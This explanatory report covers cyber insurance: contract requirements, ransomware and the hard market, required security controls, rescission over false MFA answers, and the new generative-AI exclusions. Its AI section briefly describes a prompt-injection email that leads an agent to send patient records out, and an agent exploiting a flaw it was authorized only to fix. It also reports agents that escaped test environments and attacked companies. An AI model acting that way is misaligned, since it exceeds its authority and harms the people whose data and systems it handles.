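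PartnerRe and Advisen's *Cyber Insurance* (2021) put the figure for third-party requirements at 46% of 376 respondents, compared with 80% for news of other companies' losses and 57% for a company's own losses. According to the report, the small rise in third-party requirements since 2018 was probably due to prominent supply-chain attacks. But a four-point difference between two surveys of this size could easily be chance, so it is better to treat the 2018 and 2021 results as about the same.

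These are the impressions of people who sell insurance, and surveys of buyers seem at first to contradict them. In a 2022 survey of 300 US IT decision-makers commissioned by Delinea, 24% gave business contracts as a main reason for applying for cyber insurance, according to Data Centre Solutions' *Companies relying on cyber insurance?* The figure was also 24% in Delinea's *Identity Security is Critical to Obtaining and Maintaining Cyber Insurance* (2024) and in 2025, when contracts were the least common of the six reasons listed. Regulatory requirements were the most common that year at 37%, just ahead of demands from executives and boards.

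Yet Sophos, which also surveyed buyers, found that 42% of insured organizations had bought cover partly to work with clients or partners who required it. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed organizations with 100 to 5,000 employees in 14 countries for Sophos in early 2024. Sophos and Delinea both sell security products, so different commercial interests are unlikely to explain the gap between their findings.

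Much of the difference between the surveys seems to come from how many reasons people gave. Sophos's respondents chose nearly three on average, while Delinea's chose fewer than two. PartnerRe and Advisen asked for three. Dividing the percentage who cited contracts by the sum of the percentages for all reasons gives very similar results across the surveys.

| Survey | Respondents | Cited contracts or third parties | Share of all reasons given |
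|---|---|---|---|
| PartnerRe and Advisen, 2018 | 340 brokers and underwriters | 42% | 14% |
| PartnerRe and Advisen, 2021 | 376 brokers and underwriters | 46% | 15% |
| Sophos, 2024 | 4,498 insured organizations | 42% | 15% |
| Delinea, 2025 | More than 750 security leaders | 24% | 14% |

The surveys' results are similar partly by chance, because each survey offered a different list of reasons. But they suggest that contracts have been a steady, secondary reason for buying cyber insurance since at least 2018. Sophos describes the insurance as "increasingly a condition of doing business", but its survey is from a single year and can't show an increase. Delinea's three surveys don't show an increase either, though their samples differed.

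Some details of the Sophos survey also suggest caution. If customers mainly make this demand of suppliers that hold their data, technology companies should report it more than others. But they were average, at 42%, while energy companies and utilities reported it most often, at 49%. The figure was 46% among central and federal government bodies, which is strange because they seldom have to satisfy a customer's procurement department. Some respondents were probably thinking of grant conditions, regulators or general outside pressure.

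None of these surveys measures how many contracts contain an insurance clause. The clause could be much more common than they suggest, because a company that bought cyber insurance after a ransomware attack might now show its certificate to every customer and never name contracts as a reason for buying. Swiss Re estimates that only 10–20% of small and medium-sized companies have cyber insurance, which indicates that the clause is far from universal. If nearly every customer required the insurance, most small suppliers would have it, though many small and medium-sized companies sell to consumers or to other small businesses, which rarely send suppliers a list of insurance requirements.

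The requirement is probably most common where the customer is a large organization with a procurement department and standard terms. Governments are the easiest to observe because they publish their contracts. In 2017, Nevada joined a cloud-services agreement through NASPO ValuePoint, which arranges joint purchasing for US states. NASPO ValuePoint's *Participating Addendum* (2017) required each order from a Nevada state agency to include a work plan that stated an "insurance risk level for cyber liability". Agencies therefore had to consider insurance with every order, even if their staff would not otherwise have thought of it. Agreements like this can reach many suppliers at once. The successor agreement, which began in September 2026, has 58 suppliers and runs for ten years.

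### Irrelevant demands and token limits

Standard terms also require cyber insurance from suppliers for whom it makes little sense. The insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer complained in *Buying Cyber Insurance*, an article from around early 2020, that "everyone seems to be contractually demanding that everyone else buy cyber insurance". It often saw the demand in contracts for services that had little to do with data or networks. The share of its publicly traded clients with cyber insurance rose from 22% in 2016 to 39% in 2019, and it named contracts as one reason. The complaint deserves some weight because a broker earns money from this trend and has little motive to call any of it unnecessary.

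An unnecessary requirement can be expensive for a small supplier. At $20,000 a year, a $5 million policy costs 5% of the revenue from a $400,000 contract, but all of the revenue from a $20,000 one. The supplier can spread the premium over several customers, raise its price, or try to negotiate the clause away, which Woodruff Sawyer says is sometimes possible. Some suppliers will instead decline to bid, which leaves the customer with fewer options and may favor large suppliers that are already insured. Morgan Lewis warns that overly aggressive demands can also raise costs and delay deals.

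Reno's clause shows one way to limit the problem. It applies the detailed cyber requirements only to suppliers that connect to the university's systems or hold sensitive information, so a company that prints course catalogs from public files could be exempt from them. But someone then has to review each purchase, which standard terms are meant to avoid.

Woodruff Sawyer also complained that many companies bought just enough coverage to satisfy the contract, usually $5 million or $10 million, without working out how much they could lose. This lowers the figures that brokers use to compare a company's limits with its peers'.

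Whether $5 million is too little depends mainly on the supplier's size. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) found that only 0.7% of claims from companies with revenue below $2 billion (66 of 8,936) reached $5 million, compared with 24% of claims from larger companies. The $6 million breach in the example above would therefore be very unusual for a small supplier.

Sophos, however, found that insurers typically paid only 63% of an incident's total cost, and that only 1% of the organizations that claimed had recovered everything. According to Sophos' *Recovery Costs from Cyberattacks Outpace Insurance Coverage* (2024), the most common reason for a shortfall was that the total cost exceeded the policy's limit. Sophos' and NetDiligence's findings could both be right if many of these organizations had limits well below $5 million, or small sub-limits for the costs they incurred.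 The findings may also differ because Sophos relied on what IT leaders remembered, whereas NetDiligence used claims data.

For most single breaches at a small supplier, then, the basic $5 million that Woodruff Sawyer criticized would be enough. It is least adequate for a supplier that holds data for dozens or hundreds of customers, because one breach could lead to claims from all of them. An insurance clause that bases the limit on the value of one customer's contract, or even on the number of that customer's records, does not account for claims from the other customers.

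## How did insurers come to demand proof of security controls?

To satisfy the hospital group's contract, the scheduling company has to find an insurer that will accept it, and insurers now ask detailed questions about an applicant's security. Some also did so in the 1990s, but they then asked much less for about a decade, until ransomware made cyber insurance unprofitable for many of them.

Some early insurers required thorough audits. According to Woods and Wolff, Hiscox checked the security of applicants and their internet service providers before deciding whether to issue a policy. AIG gave a 25% discount to customers with a security certificate from the National Computer Security Association. The broker InsureTrust had its own auditors test clients' networks and tell the clients how to rebuild them.

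One insurer estimated in 2000 that the best performers spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar helping clients prevent losses. At that rate, a $200,000 premium would pay for $60,000 of auditing and advice, but a $2,000 premium would pay for only $600, or a few hours of a consultant's time. Audits like these were practical only while insurers had few customers, most of them large.

High profits attracted more insurers, and between about 2007 and 2017 they competed for customers in a soft market. Many replaced audits with questionnaires. Companies tended to buy from whichever insurer had the shortest form and required the fewest controls, so an insurer that insisted on an audit would have lost business. A respondent to PartnerRe and Advisen's 2021 survey called this a "race to the bottom".

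The short forms gave underwriters little to base a price on. In filings with state regulators, some insurers said they had estimated or guessed their prices, or had looked at what competitors charged. This lack of information cost them little at the time because they had few claims. Their main expense was lawsuits over stolen data, and some found that the best way to limit it was to bring in a lawyer soon after a breach, which worked whether or not the policyholder had good security.

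### Ransomware and the hard market

Ransomware encrypts a company's files, and the attackers demand payment for the key. They may also copy the data first and threaten to publish it. Thieves who wanted payment card numbers had mostly attacked large companies, but a ransomware gang can extort any company that needs its own files. So even a small manufacturer with no valuable customer data could now file a large insurance claim.

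The table shows loss ratios for six US cyber insurers, which Woods and Wolff took from NAIC reports.

| Insurer | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | 36.1% | 55.4% | 100.6% | 130.6% | 47.6% |
| Axis Capital | 7.1% | 18.5% | 46.2% | 105.2% | 85.9% |
| Chubb | 28.6% | 27.7% | 61.0% | 76.9% | 53.8% |
| CNA | 26.8% | 33.2% | 105.7% | 87.5% | 26.5% |
| Hartford | 16.4% | 31.6% | 25.4% | 16.3% | 15.5% |
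| Travelers | 22.5% | 32.1% | 85.5% | 72.7% | 34.8% |

Across the largest cyber insurers, the median loss ratio (claims costs as a share of premiums) roughly tripled between 2018 and 2021, to about 75%. Ransomware did not hurt every insurer equally. In 2021, AIG had about $1.31 in claims costs for every dollar of premium, before paying brokers or staff, while Hartford stayed profitable throughout the period.

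Insurers raised their prices sharply. In 2021, according to NAIC, US-based insurers' total premiums rose 75% while the number of policies fell 6.8%. The average premium per policy therefore rose by about 88%.

Insurers also sold far more non-admitted policies, which let them change wording and prices without regulators' approval. Premiums from these policies rose almost sixfold between 2020 and 2022, from $738 million to $4.27 billion, while premiums from admitted policies rose by less than half.

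Many policies also began to cover less. In PartnerRe and Advisen's 2021 survey, 46% of underwriters said they had made notable changes to their ransomware cover, most often by lowering the sub-limit. Almost half favored requiring coinsurance, meaning the buyer pays a share of any ransom. With 50% coinsurance, a company that paid a $1 million ransom would recover at most $500,000.

Restrictions on cover can fail in court if they are badly drafted. Insurance Business' *Court blocks HSB's ransomware sub-limit in first-of-its-kind cyber ruling* describes a February 2026 decision by a federal court in Texas. HSB Specialty had treated a $250,000 ransomware sub-limit as the most it owed CiCi Enterprises for an attack, but the court found that the sub-limit did not cap the policy's separate cover for extortion.

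Insurers' other response was to demand better security. Companies could now need multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection and response to buy a policy. Insurers chose these requirements with little data. One told researchers that it had overhauled its ransomware underwriting after heavy losses in 2020, but that the changes came "from my understanding and not from real data". In a Marsh and Microsoft survey of more than 650 decision-makers, described in *Cyber cover worth paying for?*, 41% said insurers' demands had influenced their decisions to add or strengthen controls.

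Loss ratios fell in 2022, but this is weak evidence that the new controls worked. If claims stay the same and premiums double, the loss ratio halves. Woods and Wolff also suggest that the war in Ukraine may have disrupted ransomware gangs.

### How the main controls work against ransomware

Suppose a criminal buys the password of an employee at the scheduling company. The criminal logs in remotely late on a Friday, takes over an administrator's account, copies the patient database, deletes the backups and encrypts the servers. Different security controls could interrupt this attack at different points.

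**Multi-factor authentication** could stop an attacker at the login, because a password alone would not be enough. It has to protect every route into the company's systems, including email, remote access and administrators' accounts. The type of second proof also matters, because an attacker can trick an employee into typing a texted code into a fake website, then enter it on the real one within seconds. A passkey or physical security key is "phishing-resistant" because it will not complete a login on a fake site.

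If the criminal gets in anyway, **endpoint detection and response** software may detect unusual behavior, such as a laptop suddenly encrypting thousands of files, and can then cut that laptop off from the network. It protects only the computers it is installed on, and NAIC warns that attackers increasingly disable it early in an attack.

**Continuous monitoring** means somebody reads the alerts at all hours and can act on them. If the software raises an alert on Friday night and nobody looks at it until Monday, the criminal has the weekend to work. A company of thirty people would probably hire an outside firm to do this, which is called managed detection and response. Sophos sells this service and says many insurers offer its users better access to cover and lower costs.

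**Tested backups** let the company restore its files without buying the key. At least one copy must be inaccessible to an attacker with an administrator's password. The company has to test its backups because they can run every night and still omit a database that the software needs. Even if the company restores everything, the criminal can still demand money not to publish the stolen patient records.

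An **incident response plan** sets out who can shut down the servers, who calls the insurer, and how employees will communicate if email is down. It can save hours while an attack is spreading, though it does not keep attackers out.

### One application, step by step

The scheduling company asks its broker for a $5 million policy, and the broker sends it a questionnaire about its revenue, data, past incidents and security. In *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS for Cyber Insurance Brokers*, Wilson Elser lawyers Bortnick and Meer recommend asking whether multi-factor authentication protects email, servers and remote access, whether backups are online or offline, and how the company prevents fraudulent transfers. They add that many chief executives may not fully understand such questions, so whoever runs the company's technology should help answer them.

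The insurer may then scan the company's systems from outside. Some insurers need only the company's email domain to find its internet-facing systems and check them for outdated software or exposed remote-login services. By 2021, 65% of underwriters surveyed by PartnerRe and Advisen scanned applicants. A scan is cheap and doesn't depend on the applicant's honesty, but it can't show whether the company has ever tested its backups.

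The underwriter can ask for evidence that controls inside the network are deployed, such as a report from the security software. Bortnick and Meer advise applicants to have this ready because an insurer could request it at any time. It is unclear how often insurers ask, and many probably accept a small company's answers if the scan finds nothing alarming. Some insurers can get data directly from a cloud provider instead. Google's program for this was initially open only to US customers with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion, so the scheduling company would have been too small.

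An executive then signs the application, and sometimes a separate statement about a particular control. Woods and Wolff note that insurers still require questionnaires even when they receive large amounts of technical data. They suggest this is because questionnaires cover management practices that automated tools cannot easily detect, and because written answers may be useful in a later dispute over coverage.

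The insurer's offer depends on what it has learned about the applicant. One respondent to PartnerRe and Advisen described adjusting ransomware cover to the applicant's controls, sometimes offering full cover and other times using sub-limits, higher retentions, coinsurance or exclusions. The scheduling company might get its $5 million limit but only $500,000 of ransomware cover until it finishes installing endpoint detection and response.

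A year later, the company has to renew the policy, and the insurer may ask for fresh proof of the old controls and require new ones. If the hospital contract runs for five years, the company has to pass this review several times. If the insurer refuses to renew at any point, the company could be in breach of the contract.

The controls also take work between renewals. *The Control Cyber Insurers Expect Is The One IT Teams Find Hardest* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,132 IT professionals by the software company Kaseya. When asked which security practice caused the most friction, 36% named multi-factor authentication, twice as many as named any other practice. Each exception an IT team grants to a frustrated employee makes the company's answer on last year's insurance application slightly less accurate.

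### Records that show detection and response work

Several kinds of record are better evidence that a company can detect and respond to an attack than an invoice for security software, which proves only that the company bought the software.

| Record | What it should show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage report | Which computers have working security software, compared with a full list of computers | Computers missing from the list |
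| Alert and log records | When the software raised an alert, who investigated, and when they isolated the computer | Attacks that raised no alert |
| Restoration test | What the company restored from backup, how long it took, and what failed | Changes made since the test |
| Exercise results | Who took part, which decisions were slow, and which problems the company then fixed | How people behave in a real emergency |

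If the scheduling company has working software on 36 of its 40 computers, its coverage is 90%. An underwriter should want to know about the other four, especially if one is the server that holds the patient database. Reinsurance News reports that Marsh found a 10% lower likelihood of a breach with each 25% increase in the share of workstations and laptops that had the software. This is a correlation, and companies that install the software everywhere may also be more careful in other ways.

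Alert records are most useful when they cover a real or simulated attack from beginning to end. If a test alert came in at 2:10 a.m. and an analyst isolated the laptop at 2:25, the company has shown that someone was watching at night. A log with no alerts is ambiguous, because there may have been nothing to detect that year or the software may have stopped working.

An exercise is usually a meeting in which managers talk through an imaginary attack. Marsh found that organizations that hold them regularly are 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. A dated report that lists failures and how the company fixed them is better evidence than a report that everything went well.

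### How a false answer can void a policy

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois with about 150 employees, bought a $1 million cyber policy from Travelers that took effect on April 4, 2022. ICS suffered a ransomware attack in May. On July 6, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, which means canceling it as though it had never existed.

The dispute was about multi-factor authentication (MFA). According to Reed Smith (2022), a law firm, Travelers alleged that ICS had claimed to require MFA for email, remote access, servers and other parts of its network. ICS's chief executive had signed both an application and a separate statement saying so, according to H-ISAC's *Hacking Health Care* (2022). Travelers said in its complaint that ICS "only used MFA to protect its firewall", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract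 With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). The attackers had reached a server without MFA.

ICS told Travelers about an earlier ransomware attack, in December 2020, in which hackers had used an administrator's username and password. It said it had since improved its security. That attack probably made ICS's answer about multi-factor authentication more important to Travelers, because multi-factor authentication is the control most likely to stop someone with a stolen password.

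On August 26, the two sides filed a joint agreement to rescind the policy, and the court entered an order and judgment on August 30 without deciding who was right. ICS received nothing for the attack, and each side paid its own legal costs. Because ICS did not contest the case to the end, the case does not establish how inaccurate an answer must be to void a policy, or whether an honest misunderstanding would also void it.

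The agreement also affected people who had not signed it. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that under the agreement the policy was "null and void, from its inception" and there was no cover for "any person or entity". If the scheduling company lost its policy on the same terms, the hospital group would lose its cover as an additional insured, and the certificate it held would describe a policy that legally had never existed.

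Courts do enforce this remedy. Plunkett Cooney's *Rescission Coverage Update* (2024) describes a contested case under Illinois law in which an appeals court let an insurer rescind a waste company's general liability and auto policies over material misstatements in its application. A misstatement is material, roughly, if the truth would have affected the insurer's decision to accept the risk or the terms it offered.

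Even a company that answered its insurance application truthfully could lose cover for a breach if it later stopped using a control it had described and its policy excluded such failures. After a 2013 breach exposed medical records at Cottage Health, a hospital operator, its insurer Columbia Casualty tried to avoid paying, citing in part an exclusion for failing "to continuously implement" the controls described in the application. Inside Privacy's *Cyber Insurer Seeks to Void Data Breach Coverage* reports that Cottage Health had paid $4.125 million to settle a class action.

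Disputes like these seem uncommon. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry research group, cites a global study in which 92% of the potentially covered losses that policyholders reported fell within their cover. Only one respondent to Sophos's 2024 survey said an insurer had paid nothing on a claim.

US-based insurers closed 28,555 cyber claims without payment in 2024 and 9,941 with payment, according to the NAIC. A claim closed without payment was not necessarily refused. The loss may have been smaller than the retention, or the policyholder may have reported an incident as a precaution and nobody sued. More than a third of the unpaid claims were on excess policies, which pay only after a loss has used up the cover beneath them. None of these figures includes rescissions, so the risk of losing cover over a false answer remains unknown. That risk is probably small for most companies,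 but losing cover would be disastrous for one that has just had a serious attack.

### The insurer's approved response firms

After a breach, a policyholder often calls a hotline and chooses from a "panel", the insurer's list of approved lawyers, investigators and other specialists. The policy covers their fees. The insurer can negotiate lower prices because it sends these firms steady work, and it can compare their performance across many claims. A company of thirty people that has never had a breach would struggle to do either.

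This gives insurers considerable control over who responds to breaches. *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) examines 480 partnerships between 24 insurers and response firms and draws on interviews with 29 experts. It calls the result a "private ordering", meaning that insurers' choices, rather than public rules, largely organize the market.

The arrangement can delay the response to an attack. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) draws on 69 interviews to examine how insurers and lawyers influence incident response. Presenting the paper, Böhme (2023) noted that the victim may have to bring in an unfamiliar firm during a crisis. The investigators then need passwords, network diagrams and an explanation of how the business works, while the attack may still be spreading. The scheduling company could reduce this delay by choosing a panel firm in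 advance and including it in an exercise. If it already has a security firm it trusts, it should ask the insurer to approve that firm before buying the policy, or it may have to pay the firm's fees itself.

Lawyers often supervise the investigation. A written report on how the attackers got in would help the company fix its security, but people suing the company might obtain it, so a lawyer may want to keep the report narrow or limit who sees it. That may be sensible for the lawsuit, but it leaves the company with less to show a worried customer or the underwriter at its next renewal.

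### Using the same evidence for insurers and customers

The hospital group may also send the scheduling company a security questionnaire with many of the same questions as the insurer's. The company could use the same evidence for both, such as a report showing multi-factor authentication on every account or the record of a restoration test. Without up-to-date records, it might lose either the policy or the contract.

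Sophos's 2024 survey supports part of this account. Many insured organizations had bought cover partly to satisfy clients or partners, and 76% of organizations that had improved their defenses to get better insurance said the improvements had enabled them to qualify for cover. A customer's demand for insurance can therefore lead a supplier to improve its security, even if the customer never asks about security. But the survey does not show that companies give insurers and customers the same documents. That is an inference from the similarity of the questions.

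A 2025 lawsuit is more direct evidence that the two demands overlap. Ace American, part of Chubb, paid more than $500,000 after a ransomware attack on its policyholder CoWorx, a staffing company, then sued CoWorx's suppliers to recover the money. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chubb Unit Sues Data, Cyber Firms Over Ransomware Costs* (2025), the insurer alleges that one supplier, Congruity 360, never set up multi-factor authentication for network logins, although its contract clearly required it. If so, CoWorx had written a standard insurance requirement into its supplier's contract, and its insurer could later use that contract to try to recover what it had paid.

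Insurers therefore have a reason to care how their policyholders choose suppliers. Marsh's list of twelve recommended controls includes managing vendor risk, and a company can show that it does this by sending its vendors questionnaires. So the hospital group could end up asking the scheduling company the same questions that its insurer asked it.

The hospital group's questions only partly overlap with the insurer's, since the group will also want to know who can see patient records and when the scheduling company deletes them. If the company gives both the same false answer, it could owe the hospital group money for breaking a promise about its security and lose the insurance that would have helped it pay.

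### How far prices and requirements have loosened

Cyber insurance has become cheaper since the hard market. The broker Howden, cited by NAIC, found that world prices had fallen 22% from their mid-2022 peak. Insurers could afford this because claims and expenses together averaged only about 70% of premiums. In the third quarter of 2026, prices were down another 4% worldwide, the thirteenth quarterly decline in a row, according to Marsh figures reported by Hemenway (2026) in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*.

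The fall in US prices may be ending. Snape (2026), in *Cyber rates keep falling*, reported in September that loss ratios were rising and price cuts were becoming harder to get. Marsh's third-quarter figures then showed US prices flat. Some insurers already had less room to cut prices. CNA's loss ratio rose from 27% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, although Chubb's had fallen to 36%.

Prices were still higher in 2024 than before the surge. The average premium per policy at US-based insurers was about $1,620 that year, more than twice the 2020 figure, though the comparison is rough because the size and type of policies changed.

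Insurers have relaxed their security requirements much less than they have cut prices. In the previous soft market, they competed by requiring less security. This time, Marsh still describes certain controls as a minimum requirement of insurers, and Hemenway reports that underwriters are looking closely at ransomware, reliance on vendors, privacy and AI. This may be partly because most applicants already meet the requirements, so they no longer put off many customers. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* reports that between 2023 and 2025, the share of organizations in Marsh's data with endpoint detection and response rose from 82% to 91%, and the share with a deadline for fixing critical software flaws rose from 53% to 89%.

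As a result, some of the old questions no longer help underwriters tell good risks from bad ones, because nearly every applicant gives the same answer. Between 90% and 100% of applicants using Marsh's self-assessment now say they have multi-factor authentication, according to *Insurers Made MFA Standard. Now They Need To Ask Which Kind* (Hinton, 2026). Yet the login company Okta found that only 14% of organizations use a phishing-resistant kind. One manufacturer required multi-factor authentication on every account but allowed text-message codes, and it lost £150,000 after an attacker took over its finance chief's account.

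An October 2026 paper from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law and the law firm Venable proposes that insurers ask which accounts and methods a company's rules cover, and whether high-risk users must use phishing-resistant methods. Yubico, which sells security keys, helped with the paper and would profit if insurers adopted the proposal. But experts from several insurers also contributed, and the weakness in the old question is real.

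The causes of losses have changed too. At the insurer Resilience, phishing, social engineering and transfer fraud made up 85.3% of losses in the first half of 2026, compared with 17.7% two years earlier. One insurer's figures can swing widely, but Coalition and Travelers also report that email and payment fraud account for about half or more of their claims. A criminal who sends a convincing fake invoice may not need to log in to the victim's systems, so the proposed questionnaire also asks whether the company confirms changes to payment details through a separate channel and requires a second person to approve them.

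## Do existing policies cover losses caused by AI?

Existing policies cover many losses caused by AI, although insurers mostly didn't intend them to. Insurers wrote the standard wording before companies used AI widely, and a policy that covers defamation or a data breach usually does so whether a person or a machine made the mistake. The industry calls this cover "silent AI", by analogy with silent cyber. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that traditional policies covered AI losses because no wording excluded them. Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording that excludes these losses.

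### A wrong payment, a defamatory chatbot and a biased hiring tool

Suppose the scheduling company has three mishaps. Its accounts-payable agent sends $80,000 to the wrong firm, its website chatbot tells a visitor that a competitor's owner is a convicted fraudster, and its hiring tool ranks older applicants lower.

The payment is the hardest loss to claim for, because general liability and errors and omissions policies do not cover the company's own lost money. According to CSIS, a loss of financial assets requires a separate crime policy, which most companies do not have. Crime policies normally cover only losses caused by a crime, and this agent only misread an invoice. The company would have a better claim if a criminal had deceived the agent with a fake invoice. But cover for this kind of fraud often refers to an employee being deceived, and an insurer could argue that software is not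 an employee.

Such claims can lead to disputes even when a person makes the payment. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in 2024 after criminals impersonated its executives on video calls and persuaded an employee to transfer the money. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes (2026) expects insurers and policyholders to disagree over whether a transfer like this is voluntary or fraudulent.

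The competitor's owner could sue for defamation, which general liability policies usually cover as part of "personal and advertising injury". In one such case, Wolf River Electric, a solar installer, is suing Google for at least $110 million, alleging that Google's AI search summaries contained false claims about its business practices. The standard general liability form excludes defamation claims against companies whose business is publishing, broadcasting or internet search, so they need media liability insurance. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some media policies now have lower limits or exclusions for AI too.

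A rejected applicant's claim would fall under employment practices liability insurance, which covers an employer against claims of discrimination, harassment or wrongful dismissal. This policy fits best because it covers discrimination regardless of how the employer chose whom to reject. However, according to Leung and colleagues, underwriters increasingly want to see documented controls against bias. Cover is less certain if the applicant sues the company that sold the tool. The applicant never applied to work there, so the seller's employment policy may not cover the claim, and its errors and omissions insurer may argue that it never agreed to cover discrimination.

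### Why cyber policies fit an agent's mistakes badly

Most cyber policies pay after a specific security event, such as an attack on a server or unauthorized access to data. An agent can cause the same damage using access the company gave it. Claims Journal describes a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws. The agent exploits one, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. The company would have to pay for lawyers and notification letters as it would after a theft, but its insurer could argue that there was no unauthorized access.

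The company could reply that it authorized the agent to fix a flaw, not to exploit it. Cyber policies commonly cover data theft by an employee who uses a valid password, so access can be unauthorized even when the login is genuine. This argument is good when an agent has gone beyond its instructions, but it does not help when the agent stayed within them and chose badly.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. Suppose instructions hidden in an email make an agent send patient records to an attacker. Leung and colleagues leave open whether this is "unauthorized access" to a computer system. The attacker wrote the instructions but never logged in, and the agent used its own access to open an email it was supposed to read. Researchers reported a flaw of this type, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attack through it would not have needed the user to click on anything.

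Insurers may also disagree about who counts as an attacker. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies without direct human instruction, though nobody reported any damage. A company attacked this way could easily show that the access was unauthorized, but it might have more trouble making a claim if its policy defined an attacker as a person.

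A study of past incidents suggests that the poor fit is common. Erin Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them, or 92%. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the result, as the head of a company that aims to give underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk. The study was also about prevention rather than insurance cover, but an incident that neither multi-factor authentication nor security software could have interrupted probably did not involve a break-in.

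In August 2026, Claims Journal reported that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies and adapting the wording for AI agents. Most of this work clarified how existing terms apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE said losses remain covered when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, and that it was improving protection for certain AI risks. Beazley said companies wanted AI risks included in broad cyber policies and that it was developing new cover. Ryan Kratz of MSIG said only that insurers would need to keep reviewing their wording.

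QBE's assurance would help the company whose agent exposed sensitive data, if QBE accepted that as a conventional cyber incident. It would not help with the $80,000 payment, which didn't lead to a cyber incident. Some insurers are discussing exclusions for this situation, in which an agent works as designed and makes an expensive decision. Others want to exclude losses that occur when a single AI model fails and harms many policyholders at once.

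### What the new exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office, which wrote the data exclusions of 2001 and 2014, introduced three optional endorsements for generative AI in January 2026. Carrier Management (2026) describes them:

| Form | Policy it amends | What it excludes if generative AI is involved |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
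| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents. (Verisk owns the Insurance Services Office.) An agent built on a language model seems to meet this definition even when it causes harm through an action rather than through writing, because it can still produce text. It is less clear whether the definition includes older kinds of AI. Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated vision system that passes an entire run of defective products. A "pass" could be a "response", but few engineers would call the system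 generative.

The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that many US courts read broadly. Suppose a builder asks a chatbot to draft a safety notice, the notice omits a warning, and a visitor falls through a hole in the floor. The builder's general liability policy is meant to cover such injuries. But if the policy includes the CG 40 47 exclusion, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of the AI-drafted notice, and the builder would reply that the unsafe floor caused it.

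W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. It excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity". The word "alleged" matters because liability insurers often have to defend a policyholder even against a false claim. CSIS points out that Berkley's wording lets the insurer invoke the exclusion as soon as a plaintiff asserts that AI was involved. A company that had never used AI could then have to pay for its own defense.

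Leung and colleagues checked a list of 55 AI threats and found that Berkley's wording excludes 39, while the standard forms clearly exclude only 3. They warn that a court could read the standard forms much more broadly. The next table shows how each exclusion would apply to the scheduling company's three earlier losses and to a fourth, in which an agent the company sold misdirects a customer's money.

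| Loss | Without an AI exclusion | With CG 40 47 on the general liability policy | With Berkley's wording on the errors and omissions policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misdirects the company's money | Doubtful under any policy | No change | No change |
| Agent misdirects a customer's money | Errors and omissions | No change | Cover lost |
| Chatbot defames someone | General liability | Cover lost | No change |
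| Hiring tool discriminates | Employment practices | No change | No change |

The standard forms therefore have little effect on the cover that matters most for agents that handle money or data, because general liability policies mostly did not provide it anyway. Exclusions in errors and omissions policies are a greater threat to companies that sell agents. Some insurers have also written their own definitions of generative AI, which can name autonomous agents, according to Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*.

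An insurer can also reduce cover for AI losses without excluding them. CSIS describes cyber and errors-and-omissions policies that cover AI losses only up to a sub-limit, which is a small fraction of the policy's full limit.

### Filing an exclusion and using it

In most states, insurers that sell admitted policies must file new wording with the state regulator. CSIS cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests by subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI-related damages. CSIS does not explain how The Information arrived at the figure.

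Insuraviews, a company that collects insurance filings, found that regulators had approved just over 41% of requests and rejected fewer than 1% between January 1 and April 21, 2026, according to Big "I". If the rest were still awaiting a decision, regulators had approved at least 97% of the requests they had decided. Pending requests may explain why the 41% is so far below the 80%, or the two sources may have counted different filings. Both sources indicate that regulators rarely refuse. When they do, their reasons include excessively broad wording and a missing definition of generative AI.

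Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't oblige it to. Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool". An insurer may file early because approval can take months, then add the exclusion only to the policies of customers that seem risky. AIG obtained permission to exclude generative AI but said it had no current plans to do so. Approval figures also omit exclusions in non-admitted policies, some of which excluded AI before the standard forms appeared.

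Nobody seems to know how many policies now exclude AI. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms at Verisk, told Claims Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, puts the number of general liability policies with an exclusion in the thousands. Hinton cites the same publication for a count of 2,369 exclusion "records" in force across 49 states by mid-2026. If a record is an approved form rather than a policy, one record could apply to no customers or to tens of thousands.

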